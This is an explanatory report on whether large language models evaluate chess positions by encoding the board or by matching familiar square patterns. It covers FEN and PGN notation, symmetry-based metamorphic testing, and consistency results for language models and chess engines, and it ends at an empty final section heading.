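# Do large language models encode the chessboard or match familiar coordinates?

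## The two explanations and the chess needed to compare them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. That text includes chess game records, opening manuals and annotated positions, so if someone types in a position and asks who stands better or what to play, the reply may well be sensible. This could be because the model has computed where the pieces stand and what they can do, or because the prompt resembles positions that appeared many times in the training text, written in the usual notation.

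The two explanations are harder to tell apart than they sound. A chessboard has eight files (columns), lettered a to h from White's left, and eight ranks (rows), numbered 1 to 8 from White's side, so every square has a name such as c3. Suppose White has a knight on c3 and a king on e1, Black has a bishop on b4, and d2 is empty. The bishop's diagonal runs from b4 through c3 and d2 to e1. If the knight left c3, the bishop would attack the king. The rules forbid White to expose its own king to attack, so the knight cannot move. Chess players call this a pin, and this one occurs in very many games.

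A model could get the pin right by following the diagonal. To do that, it needs the board state, which consists of the piece on each square, the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant square (the last two are explained below). The strong version of this explanation is that the model has a *robust encoding*, an internal representation of the board state that supports the same judgement however the position is oriented or written. The rival explanation is that the model relies on *coordinate templates*, which are learned links between particular pieces on particular named squares and an answer. For example, it could link "bishop b4, knight c3, king e1" to "pinned" without following the diagonal.

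Reflecting the board left to right swaps the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file, and so on. The bishop is then on g4, the knight on f3 and the king on d1, with e2 empty. The knight still cannot legally move, but the template for b4, c3 and e1 no longer matches. A different template might even apply instead, because a black bishop on g4 facing a white knight on f3 is also a familiar pattern. In that pattern White's queen is usually on d1, so the knight may legally move, although Black can then capture the queen.

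Both explanations predict the right answer on the original squares, so a high score on ordinary positions cannot show which is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) points out that a model can agree closely with a strong chess program and still contradict itself on positions that should receive the same evaluation.

The two explanations are the ends of a range. A model might read every piece correctly but judge the position badly, as a beginner might. It might use templates for the first ten moves, where games often repeat one another, and calculate after that, roughly as human players with memorised openings do. Hu and colleagues describe another intermediate possibility, in which a model has in effect learned one function for positions in their usual form and a separate, less accurate one for transformed positions. Templates also vary in size, from a whole remembered position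 down to a fragment like the pin. A model with a separate template for that pin on every diagonal would pass any test of pins, so the distinction between encoding the board and matching templates would mostly not matter there.

### Reading, updating and judging

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that to continue a game, a model must infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces of both colours stand, pick a piece that can legally move, and move it legally. Finding a good move also takes strategy.

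This report divides this work into three steps, each of which can fail while the others succeed. First, the model has to convert the text into a board. It might fail by putting a second white king on a square that should be empty. Second, it has to update the board after each move. A typical error is to move the king when castling but leave the rook in the corner. Third, it has to evaluate the position or choose a move. A model that has every piece on the right square can still evaluate a lost endgame as equal.

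The steps a model needs depend on the input. If it is given a single position, it has to read and judge that position, and it has to update the board only if it looks ahead. With a game record, it has to update the board on every move.

A wrong answer alone rarely shows which step failed. This matters because bad judgement is compatible with a perfect internal board, while placing a king where there is none is direct evidence of a problem with the board itself.

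### One position as text: FEN

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) puts a single position on one line. Its definition appears in rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of that internet newsgroup wrote together. One of their examples is an endgame with two kings and a pawn:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 5 39`

Everything before the first space describes the board, starting with rank 8 (Black's home rank) and ending with rank 1. Each rank is written from the a-file to the h-file. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's. The letters are k for king, q for queen, r for rook, b for bishop, n for knight and p for pawn. A digit gives the number of consecutive empty squares, and a slash separates one rank from the next.

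So `4k3` means that a8 to d8 are empty, a black king stands on e8, and f8 to h8 are empty. The five `8` groups are empty ranks, 7 down to 3. `4P3` means that a white pawn stands on e2 and the rest of rank 2 is empty, and `4K3` means that the white king stands on e1 and the rest of rank 1 is empty.

Five fields follow. The `w` means White is to move. The first hyphen means neither side has the right to castle, and the second means there is no en passant square. The `5` counts single moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for a draw rule, and the `39` means the game has reached its 39th move. The board state is the content of the first four fields, without the two counters.

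The string doesn't contain the names e8, e2 and e1, so a reader has to work them out by counting. For FEN, "coordinate" in "coordinate template" must therefore be read loosely, because what recurs is a letter at a certain place in the line. The white pawn and king stand on adjacent squares, but the text has `3/4` between their letters. The left–right mirror of this position, which is in practice the same ending, is written `3k4/8/8/8/8/8/3P4/3K4 w - - 5 39`.

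Software splits such text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters from a fixed list, and converts each token into a number. The language model then processes these numbers in sequence. Toshniwal and colleagues built a list of 77 tokens for chess, with one for each square name, so the moves "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" become six tokens. Hu and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture ties the tokens of a position to those of its mirror image. A model that gives both positions the same evaluation has therefore learned to do so.

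A position can also be described in prose. Hu and colleagues generated descriptions from FEN that name the square of every piece ("King g1; Rook f1, a1") and state the remaining fields. These descriptions contain the same information as the FEN, but a model doesn't have to count squares to locate each piece.

### A whole game as text: PGN

Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a game as a header (players, date, result and so on) followed by the moves. The sample in the rec.games.chess specification is a 1992 game between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, which begins:

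`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Ba4 Nf6 5. O-O`

Each number covers one move by White and one by Black. A move consists of the piece's letter and the square where it lands, with no letter for a pawn, so `e4` is a pawn move and `Nf3` brings a knight to f3. The notation omits the knight's starting square, so a reader has to know that only the knight on g1 could get there. `O-O` means castling on the king's side and names no squares.

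The notation adds a starting file or rank only when two pieces of the same kind could legally move to the same square. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, and e2 is empty. Both knights can move to e2, so the move from g1 is written `Nge2`. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king, only the g1 knight can legally move there, and the move is written `Ne2`. A reader who has lost track of the bishop cannot tell which knight moved.

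PGN thus leaves all the updating to the reader, while FEN supplies a finished board. Even one pawn move takes some bookkeeping. The starting position is

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

and after 1. e4 it becomes

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

Two ranks have changed, along with the side to move and the en passant field.

### Legal moves, castling and en passant

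The rules come from the Laws of Chess (2022) of FIDE, the international chess federation. Bishops move along diagonals, rooks along files and ranks, and queens along all of these, and none of them may jump over another piece. Knights jump to the nearest squares that are not on their own rank, file or diagonals. The king moves one square. Pawns move straight ahead and capture diagonally ahead, so they are the only pieces with a fixed direction. A legal move obeys these rules and does not leave the mover's own king under attack. A position is illegal if no series of legal moves could produce it, such as one with two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank.

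Two rules depend on history that the placement of the pieces does not show. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. A player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, or the right to castle with a particular rook once that rook has moved, even if the piece later returns to its starting square. An attacked square on the king's path, or a piece in the way, prevents castling only temporarily and does not remove the right. FEN records the remaining rights with the letters `KQkq`, where `K` and `Q` stand for White's king's side and queen's side, and `k` and `q` stand for Black's.

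When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it en passant ("in passing"), as though it had advanced only one square, but only on the next move. After 1. e4, FEN gives the skipped square, e3, even though no black pawn is near it. A model working from FEN can copy this information directly, whereas one working from PGN has to derive it from the moves.

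### Centipawns and engines

A centipawn (cp) is one hundredth of a pawn, the usual unit for evaluating a chess position. A score of +100 cp traditionally means that one side is about a pawn better off, and Hu and colleagues take 300 cp as roughly the value of a knight or a bishop. Conventions differ on whose advantage counts as positive. The rec.games.chess specification gives scores from the point of view of the side to move, while many programs give them from White's. If Black is a pawn up and has the move, the score is +100 under the first convention and −100 under the second. When the convention isn't stated, the default assumption is White's point of view. Forced checkmate can't be sensibly measured in pawns, so people give it a very large number. Hu and colleagues asked their models for values such as 30,000 or −30,000.

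These scores normally come from an engine, a program that analyses and plays chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source engines, supplies an evaluation and a best move. It searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. It scores the resulting positions with a small neural network and assumes that each side chooses its best move. "Depth" counts single moves, so depth 10 nominally means five moves by each player. In practice, Stockfish discards most sequences of moves early and follows others beyond the stated depth, so it can miss even a short forced mate.

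An engine's evaluation is therefore only an estimate, though a very good one. The unit has also changed over time. In current versions of Stockfish, an evaluation of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, whatever the material on the board, calibrated on games the program plays against itself. Stockfish also assumes that the FEN is correct and may crash on an illegal position, so researchers need separate software to test legality.

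Engines can also grade moves by centipawn loss, the amount by which a move worsens the mover's position. If White's move drops the evaluation from +50 cp to −150 cp, the loss is 200 cp.

### Where the predictions differ

One kind of evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from those numbers, such as which piece is on a given square. The other kinds of evidence come only from the model's answers.

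| Test | Robust encoding of the board state | Coordinate templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left–right mirror of a position without castling rights | Same evaluation as the original, even if both are wrong | Different evaluation, because the pieces now stand on squares with other associations |
| Unfamiliar position | Accuracy falls only as far as the position is harder to judge | Accuracy falls with distance from commonly recorded positions, even on simple boards |
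| Changed rule | Once the prompt explains the rule, the model can apply it to the pieces where they stand | Answers go on fitting ordinary chess |
| Internal activations | A probe recovers the pieces on unusual boards too, and editing the encoded board changes the answer to match | A probe recovers little, or works only for usual placements |

The predictions are less strict than the table suggests. A model whose training text included mirrored boards could have templates for both orientations and pass the mirror test. Unfamiliar positions are often hard for anyone, so a drop in accuracy means little without a measure of their difficulty. When a rule is changed, a model may track every piece perfectly and still apply the old rule it learned in training, which would be a failure of judging. Probes have the opposite weakness, because a classifier may extract a bishop's position from activations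 that play no part in the model's answer. The last row therefore includes an edit as well as a readout.

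## What chess symmetries allow one to infer

The mirror test separates the two explanations only if a position and its mirror image have the same value. The rules of chess guarantee this for some transformations of the board. For others, it holds only when the board has no pawns. If there are pawns, a model that evaluates the two positions differently may be right.

Hu and colleagues write the relation as

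V(g·s) = χ(g) V(s)

where s is a board state and V(s) is its value from White's point of view if both players play perfectly. If White can force checkmate, V(s) is +M, where M is some large number. If Black can force it, V(s) is −M, and a drawn position has the value 0. The letter g stands for a transformation, such as the left–right mirror, and g·s is the position it produces from s. Finally, χ(g) (the Greek letter chi) is −1 if the transformation exchanges the colours and +1 if it doesn't. So a mirrored position should keep its value, and a colour-swapped position should have the same value with the opposite sign.

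The minus sign is needed only because the scores are from White's side. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that scores positions from the side of the player to move. A colour swap gives the other player both the pieces and the move, so the player to move is as well off as before and Leela's score should stay the same. A researcher who confuses the two conventions will mark a model's correct answers as wrong. The first version of Hu and colleagues' study, from December 2025, left out the minus sign when it stated the relation for colour inversion, but the current version includes it.

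The relation holds for g if g maps every legal move to a legal move and every checkmate to a checkmate. Every winning line from s then has a winning counterpart from g·s, and every defence has a counterpart too. One can show this without any knowledge of strategy, by checking that g preserves each rule.

For most positions, nobody can compute V. An engine's centipawn score estimates V on a finer scale and should obey the same relation, since a two-pawn advantage is worth the same on either side of the board.

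### Where the relation holds

Mirroring the board left to right doesn't change how pawns move, because they still advance in the same direction, but it breaks castling. White's king starts on e1, which the mirror maps to d1, and the rules don't allow a king to castle from d1. The two kinds of castling also aren't mirror images of each other, since the king ends up on g1, one file from the edge, or on c1, two files from the edge. The mirror is therefore exact only for positions without castling rights. Any en passant square has to be mirrored along with the pawns, for example from e3 to d3.

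It is easy to mirror a position incorrectly. In the first version of their study, Hu and colleagues described a protocol that exchanged the castling letters `K` and `Q` when mirroring a position and left the en passant square unchanged. Under the ordinary rules of chess, neither step gives an equivalent position. The current version treats mirroring as a symmetry only for positions without castling rights.

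The colour swap has no such restriction. It reflects the ranks, so white pawns moving up the board become black pawns moving down it. A white king on e1 becomes a black king on e8, where Black's king starts, and each castling right passes to the other player (`K` becomes `k`, `Q` becomes `q`, and the reverse). An en passant square on e3 becomes e6. Fluri and colleagues call this operation position mirroring and say it applies to arbitrary positions.

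Rotating the board by 180° while the pieces keep their colours is much more restrictive, because it can turn the position into a different game. The pawn ending from the explanation of FEN has White's king on e1, White's pawn on e2 and Black's king on e8. After the rotation, White's king is on d8, the pawn is on d7 and Black's king is on d1. The pawn needed five moves to reach the last rank and now needs one, so White can move the king out of the way and promote on the next move.

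Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that, in general, "symmetries cannot be assumed". The rules of the board game Go are the same in every orientation, so the program AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), did not use them, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside.

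Without pawns or castling rights, though, chess is as symmetric as Go. No remaining piece has a fixed direction, so all eight orientations of the board are equivalent. Swapping the colours of the pieces and the side to move also gives an equivalent position, but reverses the sign of the evaluation. Each position therefore has 16 versions, including the original, or fewer if the position is itself symmetric.

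| Transformation | Value from White's side | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left–right mirror | Unchanged | No castling rights |
| Colour swap | Sign reversed | None, if castling rights change hands too |
| Mirror and colour swap together (a 180° rotation that also exchanges the colours) | Sign reversed | No castling rights |
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270°, and the other reflections, with colours kept | Unchanged | No pawns and no castling rights |
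| Colours and side to move exchanged, pieces left in place | Sign reversed | No pawns and no castling rights |

Test sets don't always meet these conditions. Hu and colleagues removed the pawns for their rotation test, but in 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position has castling rights that the rotated one lacks. Those pairs are equivalent only to within 80 centipawns, the largest difference the researchers allowed between Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions.

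### An example with a king and a rook

Suppose White has a king on d2 and a rook on d1, Black has only a king on d5, and it is White's move:

`8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4 w - - 0 1`

There are no pawns and no castling rights, so every row of the table applies.

The left–right mirror exchanges the d-file with the e-file. White's king goes to e2, the rook to e1 and Black's king to e5. In the FEN, this reverses the characters within each rank, so that `3k4` becomes `4k3`:

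`8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4K3/4R3 w - - 0 1`

The 180° rotation reverses the files and the ranks. White's king goes from d2 to e7, the rook from d1 to e8, and Black's king from d5 to e4. One gets the new text by reading the whole piece field backwards:

`4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8 w - - 0 1`

The colour swap keeps the files and reverses the ranks. White's king on d2 becomes a black king on d7, the rook becomes a black rook on d8, and Black's king becomes a white king on d4. The order of the ranks reverses, capital and lowercase letters change places, and Black is now to move:

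`3r4/3k4/8/8/3K4/8/8/8 b - - 0 1`

A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, and here the rook is safe because its own king protects it. White can therefore force a win in the original position, its mirror and its rotation, so each has the value +M. In the colour-swapped position, Black has the rook and wins, so the value is −M.

The moves correspond as well. In the original, White can move the rook from d1 to e1, which stops Black's king from crossing the e-file. In the mirror, the same move is e1 to d1, which stops the king from crossing the d-file. In the rotation it is e8 to d8, and in the colour swap Black plays d8 to e8. A player who understood why the move is useful in one of these positions would understand it in all four, but a template that linked "king d2, rook d1, king d5" to the move Re1 would not help in the other three.

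### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software engineers used such relations to test programs long before anyone applied them to language models. Testing normally requires a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a method that works without one. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

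One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links work in both directions. On a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But the shortest distance from c to a must equal the shortest distance from a to c, so a tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again. Their sample program has a bug that makes it record the distance of each new path it finds to a point without checking that it is shorter than the old one. On a small network, it gave 34 as the distance from c to a. Running it from a to c, and separately on the two parts of the journey, c to b and b to a, exposed the bug.

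Metamorphic testing is useful for language models because the correct output may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In chess, Stockfish can serve as an approximate oracle, so researchers can run both metamorphic and oracle-based tests and compare them.

Fluri and colleagues state the logic in general form. Let P be a relation between inputs, such as "the second position is the mirror image of the first", and let Q be the relation that must then hold between the true answers, such as "the two values are equal". If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, the model must be wrong on at least one input, though the test does not reveal which. A single violation proves that the model is inconsistent, but proving that a model is consistent on all inputs is usually very hard.

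One can also say how wrong the model must be. Write f(s) for the model's evaluation of s. Because the correct values obey the symmetry relation,

f(s) − χ(g) f(g·s) = [f(s) − V(s)] − χ(g) [f(g·s) − V(g·s)]

The left side is the gap between the model's two answers, with the sign of one reversed if the colours have been swapped. The right side contains only the model's two errors. The sizes of the errors must therefore add up to at least the size of the gap, so at least one error must be half the gap or more. These bounds can be calculated without an engine and hold for any evaluation scale that respects the symmetry.

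### A pair that fails and a pair that passes

Hu and colleagues give one pair from their colour-swap set in full. The original, row 124 of the set, is

`4q2r/2pbnpnp/pr2k3/1pP4N/N3p1Pp/P1P1P2B/R4R2/2BK4 b - - 1 32`

and its colour swap is

`2bk4/r4r2/p1p1p2b/n3P1pP/1Pp4n/PR2K3/2PBNPNP/4Q2R w - - 1 32`

Stockfish evaluates the original at −447 cp and the colour swap at +425 cp. Black is clearly better in the original, and White is clearly better in the colour swap. (Engines are not perfectly symmetric, but these two numbers are within the 60 cp that the researchers allowed.)

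Both times, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 cp and gave White a 15% chance of winning. The gap is 900 cp, so at least one answer must be off by 450 cp or more. Measured against Stockfish, the first answer is off by 3 cp and the second by 875 cp. Anyone who had tested only the original position would have concluded that Claude evaluated it almost perfectly.

The model might have misread the board, read it correctly but judged it badly, or got the sign wrong. Scoring from the point of view of the side to move, instead of White's as the prompt asked, can't explain the failure, because White is to move in the colour swap and both conventions give a positive score there. Kimi K2 Turbo, a model from Moonshot AI, also kept the sign, giving −280 cp for both positions. The required answer format had no room for an explanation, so Hu and colleagues could not determine the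 cause.

The cause of a failed metamorphic test is hard to find in a language model, on other tasks as well as in chess. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations for ordinary language tasks, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for individual relations. A failed test in ordinary software leads a programmer to a line of code, whereas the cause of these failures may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

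DeepSeek Chat answered −150 cp and +150 cp for the same pair, which satisfies the relation exactly. This does not show that DeepSeek encoded the board, because a far cruder method also satisfies the relation.

The traditional piece values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. In the original position, White has two rooks, two bishops, two knights and five pawns, which total 27. Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop, two knights and seven pawns, which total 35. White's total minus Black's is −8 pawns, or −800 cp. Swapping the colours exchanges the totals, so the difference becomes +800 cp.

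| Evaluator | Original (cp) | Colour swap (cp) | Sum (ideally 0) | Distance from Stockfish (cp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish | −447 | +425 | −22 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −450 | −450 | −900 | 3 and 875 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | −280 | −280 | −560 | 167 and 705 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −150 | +150 | 0 | 297 and 275 |
| Counting material | −800 | +800 | 0 | 353 and 375 |

The material count is perfectly symmetric, but it differs from the engine's evaluation by more than 350 cp on both positions. A program could compute it from the letters in the FEN after shuffling them into any order, so it can't contain a representation of where the pieces stand. It passes every symmetry test in chess for that reason, and a program that always answered 0 would be just as consistent. The material count would also stay at +100 cp when the pawn ending is rotated, although that rotation isn't a symmetry.

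This doesn't mean that DeepSeek was counting material, since its answers were much smaller than the material count and closer to Stockfish's. But consistency is far from sufficient for a robust encoding, even though it is necessary. Ruling out a material counter requires positions where the right answer changes while the material stays the same. Hu and colleagues have a set that partly does this, made of pairs of positions one move apart with similar text but clearly different engine evaluations. If the move isn't a capture or a promotion, a material counter gives both positions the same score and fails.

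### From a violated symmetry to coordinate templates

If the researchers made no error, a symmetry violation shows that the model made a mistake. To attribute that mistake to coordinate templates, one must also rule out other explanations.

The two positions must be equivalent. Ensuring this is a serious problem in tests of language models generally. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found a high rate of false alarms, most often because the transformation of the input had gone wrong. For example, a program that replaces words in a sentence may accidentally change its meaning. Chess is easier to test because a program can transform a FEN exactly, and the answers are numbers, which can be compared directly. The remaining errors, described above, involve castling rights, en passant squares and points of view. They are avoidable, and excluding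 positions with castling rights from mirror and rotation tests would remove most of them.

The gap must also be larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Language models often choose their next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where a model should always take the most probable token. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at this setting produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons. A provider's servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the computed probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

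Those percentages are for whole texts, where a changed word may not matter. In a chess evaluation, the changed token could be the minus sign. Hu and colleagues evaluated each input only once, at temperature 0, so they could not estimate this noise. It is a possible, though not very likely, explanation of Claude's answers to row 124. Researchers could easily check for noise by having the model evaluate the original position several times and comparing the spread of its answers with the gap between the original and its transformation. If repeated answers to one position differed by 80 cp on average and mirrored pairs differed by 90 cp, noise could explain almost all of the gap between mirrored pairs. The drift experiment made a similar comparison. When the researchers altered the prompts as well as repeating them, the share of distinct outputs rose from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9%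 to 27% for Llama.

Consistency should be reported alongside accuracy because a large gap between a model's evaluations of paired positions can have more than one cause. A model that judges chess poorly and makes a fresh error on every position will contradict itself on mirrored pairs even if it has learned nothing about particular squares. If a model relies on coordinate templates, it should be accurate on positions in their familiar form and clearly less accurate on the transformed ones. Checking for that pattern requires comparing the model's answers with the engine's on both halves of each pair. For the colour-swap, mirror and rotation sets, Hu and colleagues report accuracy only on the original positions.

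The inference also depends on whether the transformed position is less familiar than the original. A 180° rotation puts White's pieces at the top of the board, where they rarely stand in recorded games, but a colour swap leaves each army on its own side. The positions in the colour-swap set also came from random legal moves, so neither the original nor the swapped position in row 124 is likely to appear in any training text. Claude did make an error on that row, but there is no obvious reason why templates would have helped it more with the original than with the swap.

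## How consistent chess engines and human experts are

Even the strongest chess engines contradict themselves on equivalent positions. An engine stores the piece on each square as data and updates the board with code for the rules, so its contradictions must come from how it judges positions, not from misreading the board. Engines therefore provide a baseline for language models by showing how inconsistent a player can be despite having a perfect record of the board and playing better than any human.

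### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish on the same positions

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible continuations. Its score runs from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move wins). Fluri and colleagues gave it 400 search nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play and means it assessed roughly 400 positions before producing a score.

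For one test, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling rights, in which each player had the same four pieces. They applied seven rotations or reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. For the other, they swapped the colours in 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. They also ran both tests on Stockfish 15.1, converting its scores to Leela's scale and giving it enough search to make the two engines about equally strong. The table gives the share of positions with a difference above each threshold.

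| Engine and test | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Leela, colour swap | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Stockfish, rotations and reflections | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | <0.01% |
| Stockfish, colour swap | 25.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

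A difference of 0.05 is 2.5% of the scale and would rarely matter. A difference of 0.5 is serious, since it separates an even position from one where the player to move can expect to score 75%. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions. In the worst examples that Fluri and colleagues show, turning or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. So a superhuman program can make gross errors of this kind, but it rarely does. The language models were far less consistent under rotation. Hu and colleagues found that none of the six gave evaluations within 300 cp of each other on more than 10.6% of its 500 rotated pairs.

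The two engines' percentages are not directly comparable. Stockfish reports a certain win once a win is likely enough, while Leela gives a score of 1 only for a forced checkmate, and this inflates Stockfish's differences. Comparing the two tests within each engine is safer.

### A symmetry that can come from the input

Leela exceeded the 0.05 threshold about 50 times as often on rotations and reflections as on colour swaps. The rotation and reflection test differs in that it uses strange positions and records the worst of several comparisons. But Stockfish evaluated the same positions and did worse on colour swaps, so neither the choice of positions nor playing strength can fully explain Leela's result.

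The likely explanation is how Leela's network receives the board. Leela already scores positions from the point of view of the player to move. If it also turns the board to face that player and labels the pieces "own" and "opponent's" instead of white and black, a position and its colour-swapped version become almost the same input.

The rook ending from the previous section shows how this would work. White is to move and has a king on d2 and a rook on d1 against a king on d5. In the colour swap, Black is to move and has a king on d7 and a rook on d8 against a king on d4. Reversing the ranks for Black gives the side to move a king on d2 and a rook on d1 against a king on d5, as in the original, so the network would have no colour-swap symmetry left to learn. The left–right mirror has the pieces on e2, e1 and e5, so it would remain a different input.

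This explanation is an inference, because Fluri and colleagues do not describe Leela's input. It fits the numbers well but may be incomplete. The researchers made the engine almost perfectly deterministic, so identical inputs should receive practically identical scores. The remaining 0.4% suggests that something still differed between the positions as Leela processed them.

A system can pass a symmetry test because of its input format. A few lines of code could rewrite every FEN with Black to move as its colour swap, send it to a language model and reverse the sign of the model's evaluation. Apart from random variation, the combined system would pass the colour-swap test perfectly, even if the model relied entirely on coordinate templates. We can use the test to learn about the model only if the model receives both versions of the position unaltered.

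### More search, and a search for failures

Engines owe much of their consistency to search. Fluri and colleagues measured this for Leela with a related check, based on the principle that playing the best move should hardly change a position's evaluation. With a single node, which meant no looking ahead, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. The figure fell to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. Returns diminished, as the eightfold increase from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

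The clearest evidence on symmetry comes from Stockfish's older evaluation function, which human experts wrote by hand. With about 4.1 million nodes per position, 1.2% of pawnless positions had a difference above 0.25. With 81,000 nodes, about a fiftieth as many, the share was 12.4%, even though the evaluation function was the same. Search presumably reduces the effect of any bias in the evaluation function because it applies the rules of chess, which treat all orientations of a pawnless board alike.

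This makes a full engine a somewhat unfair comparison for a language model that must immediately answer with a number. Leela's network with one node would be a closer match, but Fluri and colleagues give one-node results only for the recommended-move check.

Random sampling also understates how badly an engine can fail, because it rarely finds the most severe failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for positions that Leela, now with 1,600 nodes, evaluated very differently after a 180° rotation. The algorithm began with 1,000 random positions and favoured those with the largest differences. It then exchanged pieces between them, made small changes such as moving a piece to another square, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Differences above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of random positions and in 0.08% to 0.2% of the positions from three runs of the algorithm,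 but differences above 0.05 became less common, falling from 15% to about 9%.

### How far Stockfish's failures matter

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) compared Stockfish 15's evaluations of related positions, using a dataset of more than 40,000 positions. It found non-negligible deviations for every relation tested, including those between a position and its symmetric or colour-swapped versions. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reran the original code and obtained very similar results, then examined whether the deviations would matter to anyone using the engine.

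Both teams accepted a pair of evaluations if either the absolute or the relative difference was small enough. The relative difference is the absolute difference divided by the sum of the two scores' absolute values. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 cp differ by 100 cp, or about 0.05 in relative terms, and both mean an easy win. Scores of 50 and 150 cp also differ by 100 cp, but the relative difference is 0.5, and the second is a much more comfortable advantage. In the rerun, about 31% of colour-swapped pairs failed with the strictest limits (10 cp and 0.05), and about 10% failed even with the loosest (100 cp and 0.5).

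Those figures come from searches to depth 10 on a dataset that included random positions, endgames and checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues suspected that this depth was too low, and the four titled players they interviewed agreed that it was not enough for any purpose. But when the researchers raised the depth to 15 or 20 on the same dataset, colour-swap failures became somewhat more common.

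Fewer pairs failed when the test used real positions and deeper search. On 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, searched to depth 20, 3.4% of reflected pairs failed on average across the range of limits. Almost none failed with absolute limits above 30 cp. For the colour swap, the median difference on Lichess positions without castling rights was about 6 cp.

Stockfish's failures can be erratic, as in one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At depth 20, Stockfish evaluated the position at +66 cp and its colour swap at −217 cp instead of −66. The two evaluations agreed within medium limits at every depth from 12 to 19 and again at 21, failed at 22 and 24, and agreed at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also ran much longer searches on 200 realistic positions and found, for each one, a depth beyond which the failures stopped.

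The researchers traced much of the inconsistency to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. The engine skips moves that, on its current estimates, cannot improve on what it has already found. Transforming the board changes the order of the legal moves, so the engine may skip different lines in the two positions. To test this, the researchers modified Stockfish to generate corresponding moves in the same order. At depth 10, this completely removed the difference in more than 95% of the random positions that had shown one, and in about 64% of the Lichess positions.

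Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is inherent to the search rather than a bug. The evidence is strong at depth 10 but weaker at depth 20, where the same change removed only about 10% of the differences for random positions and 5% for Lichess positions. The change explains about half of the differences if one accepts a remaining difference of up to 40 centipawns. Many of the largest differences arose because Stockfish found a checkmate in one position and missed it in the other.

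Move order can produce symmetry violations even when nothing has misread the board or relied on memory of where pieces usually stand. A few violations by a language model are therefore weak evidence that it uses coordinate templates, though large and frequent violations are stronger evidence.

Using Stockfish as a baseline on Hu and colleagues' test sets is also complicated, because they kept only pairs on which Stockfish's own evaluations nearly matched. This was a sensible precaution at depth 10, but it guarantees that Stockfish looks consistent on those pairs. Its natural rate of inconsistency has to be measured on unfiltered positions.

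The importance of a given number of centipawns also depends on the position. Martin and colleagues quote one interview reply that a gain of 30 cp can be significant in a quiet position, and another that even a loss of 500 cp can be acceptable in a chaotic one. By those standards, a fixed limit of 300 cp is very lenient in quiet positions and sometimes strict in chaotic ones.

### Human memory for mirrored boards

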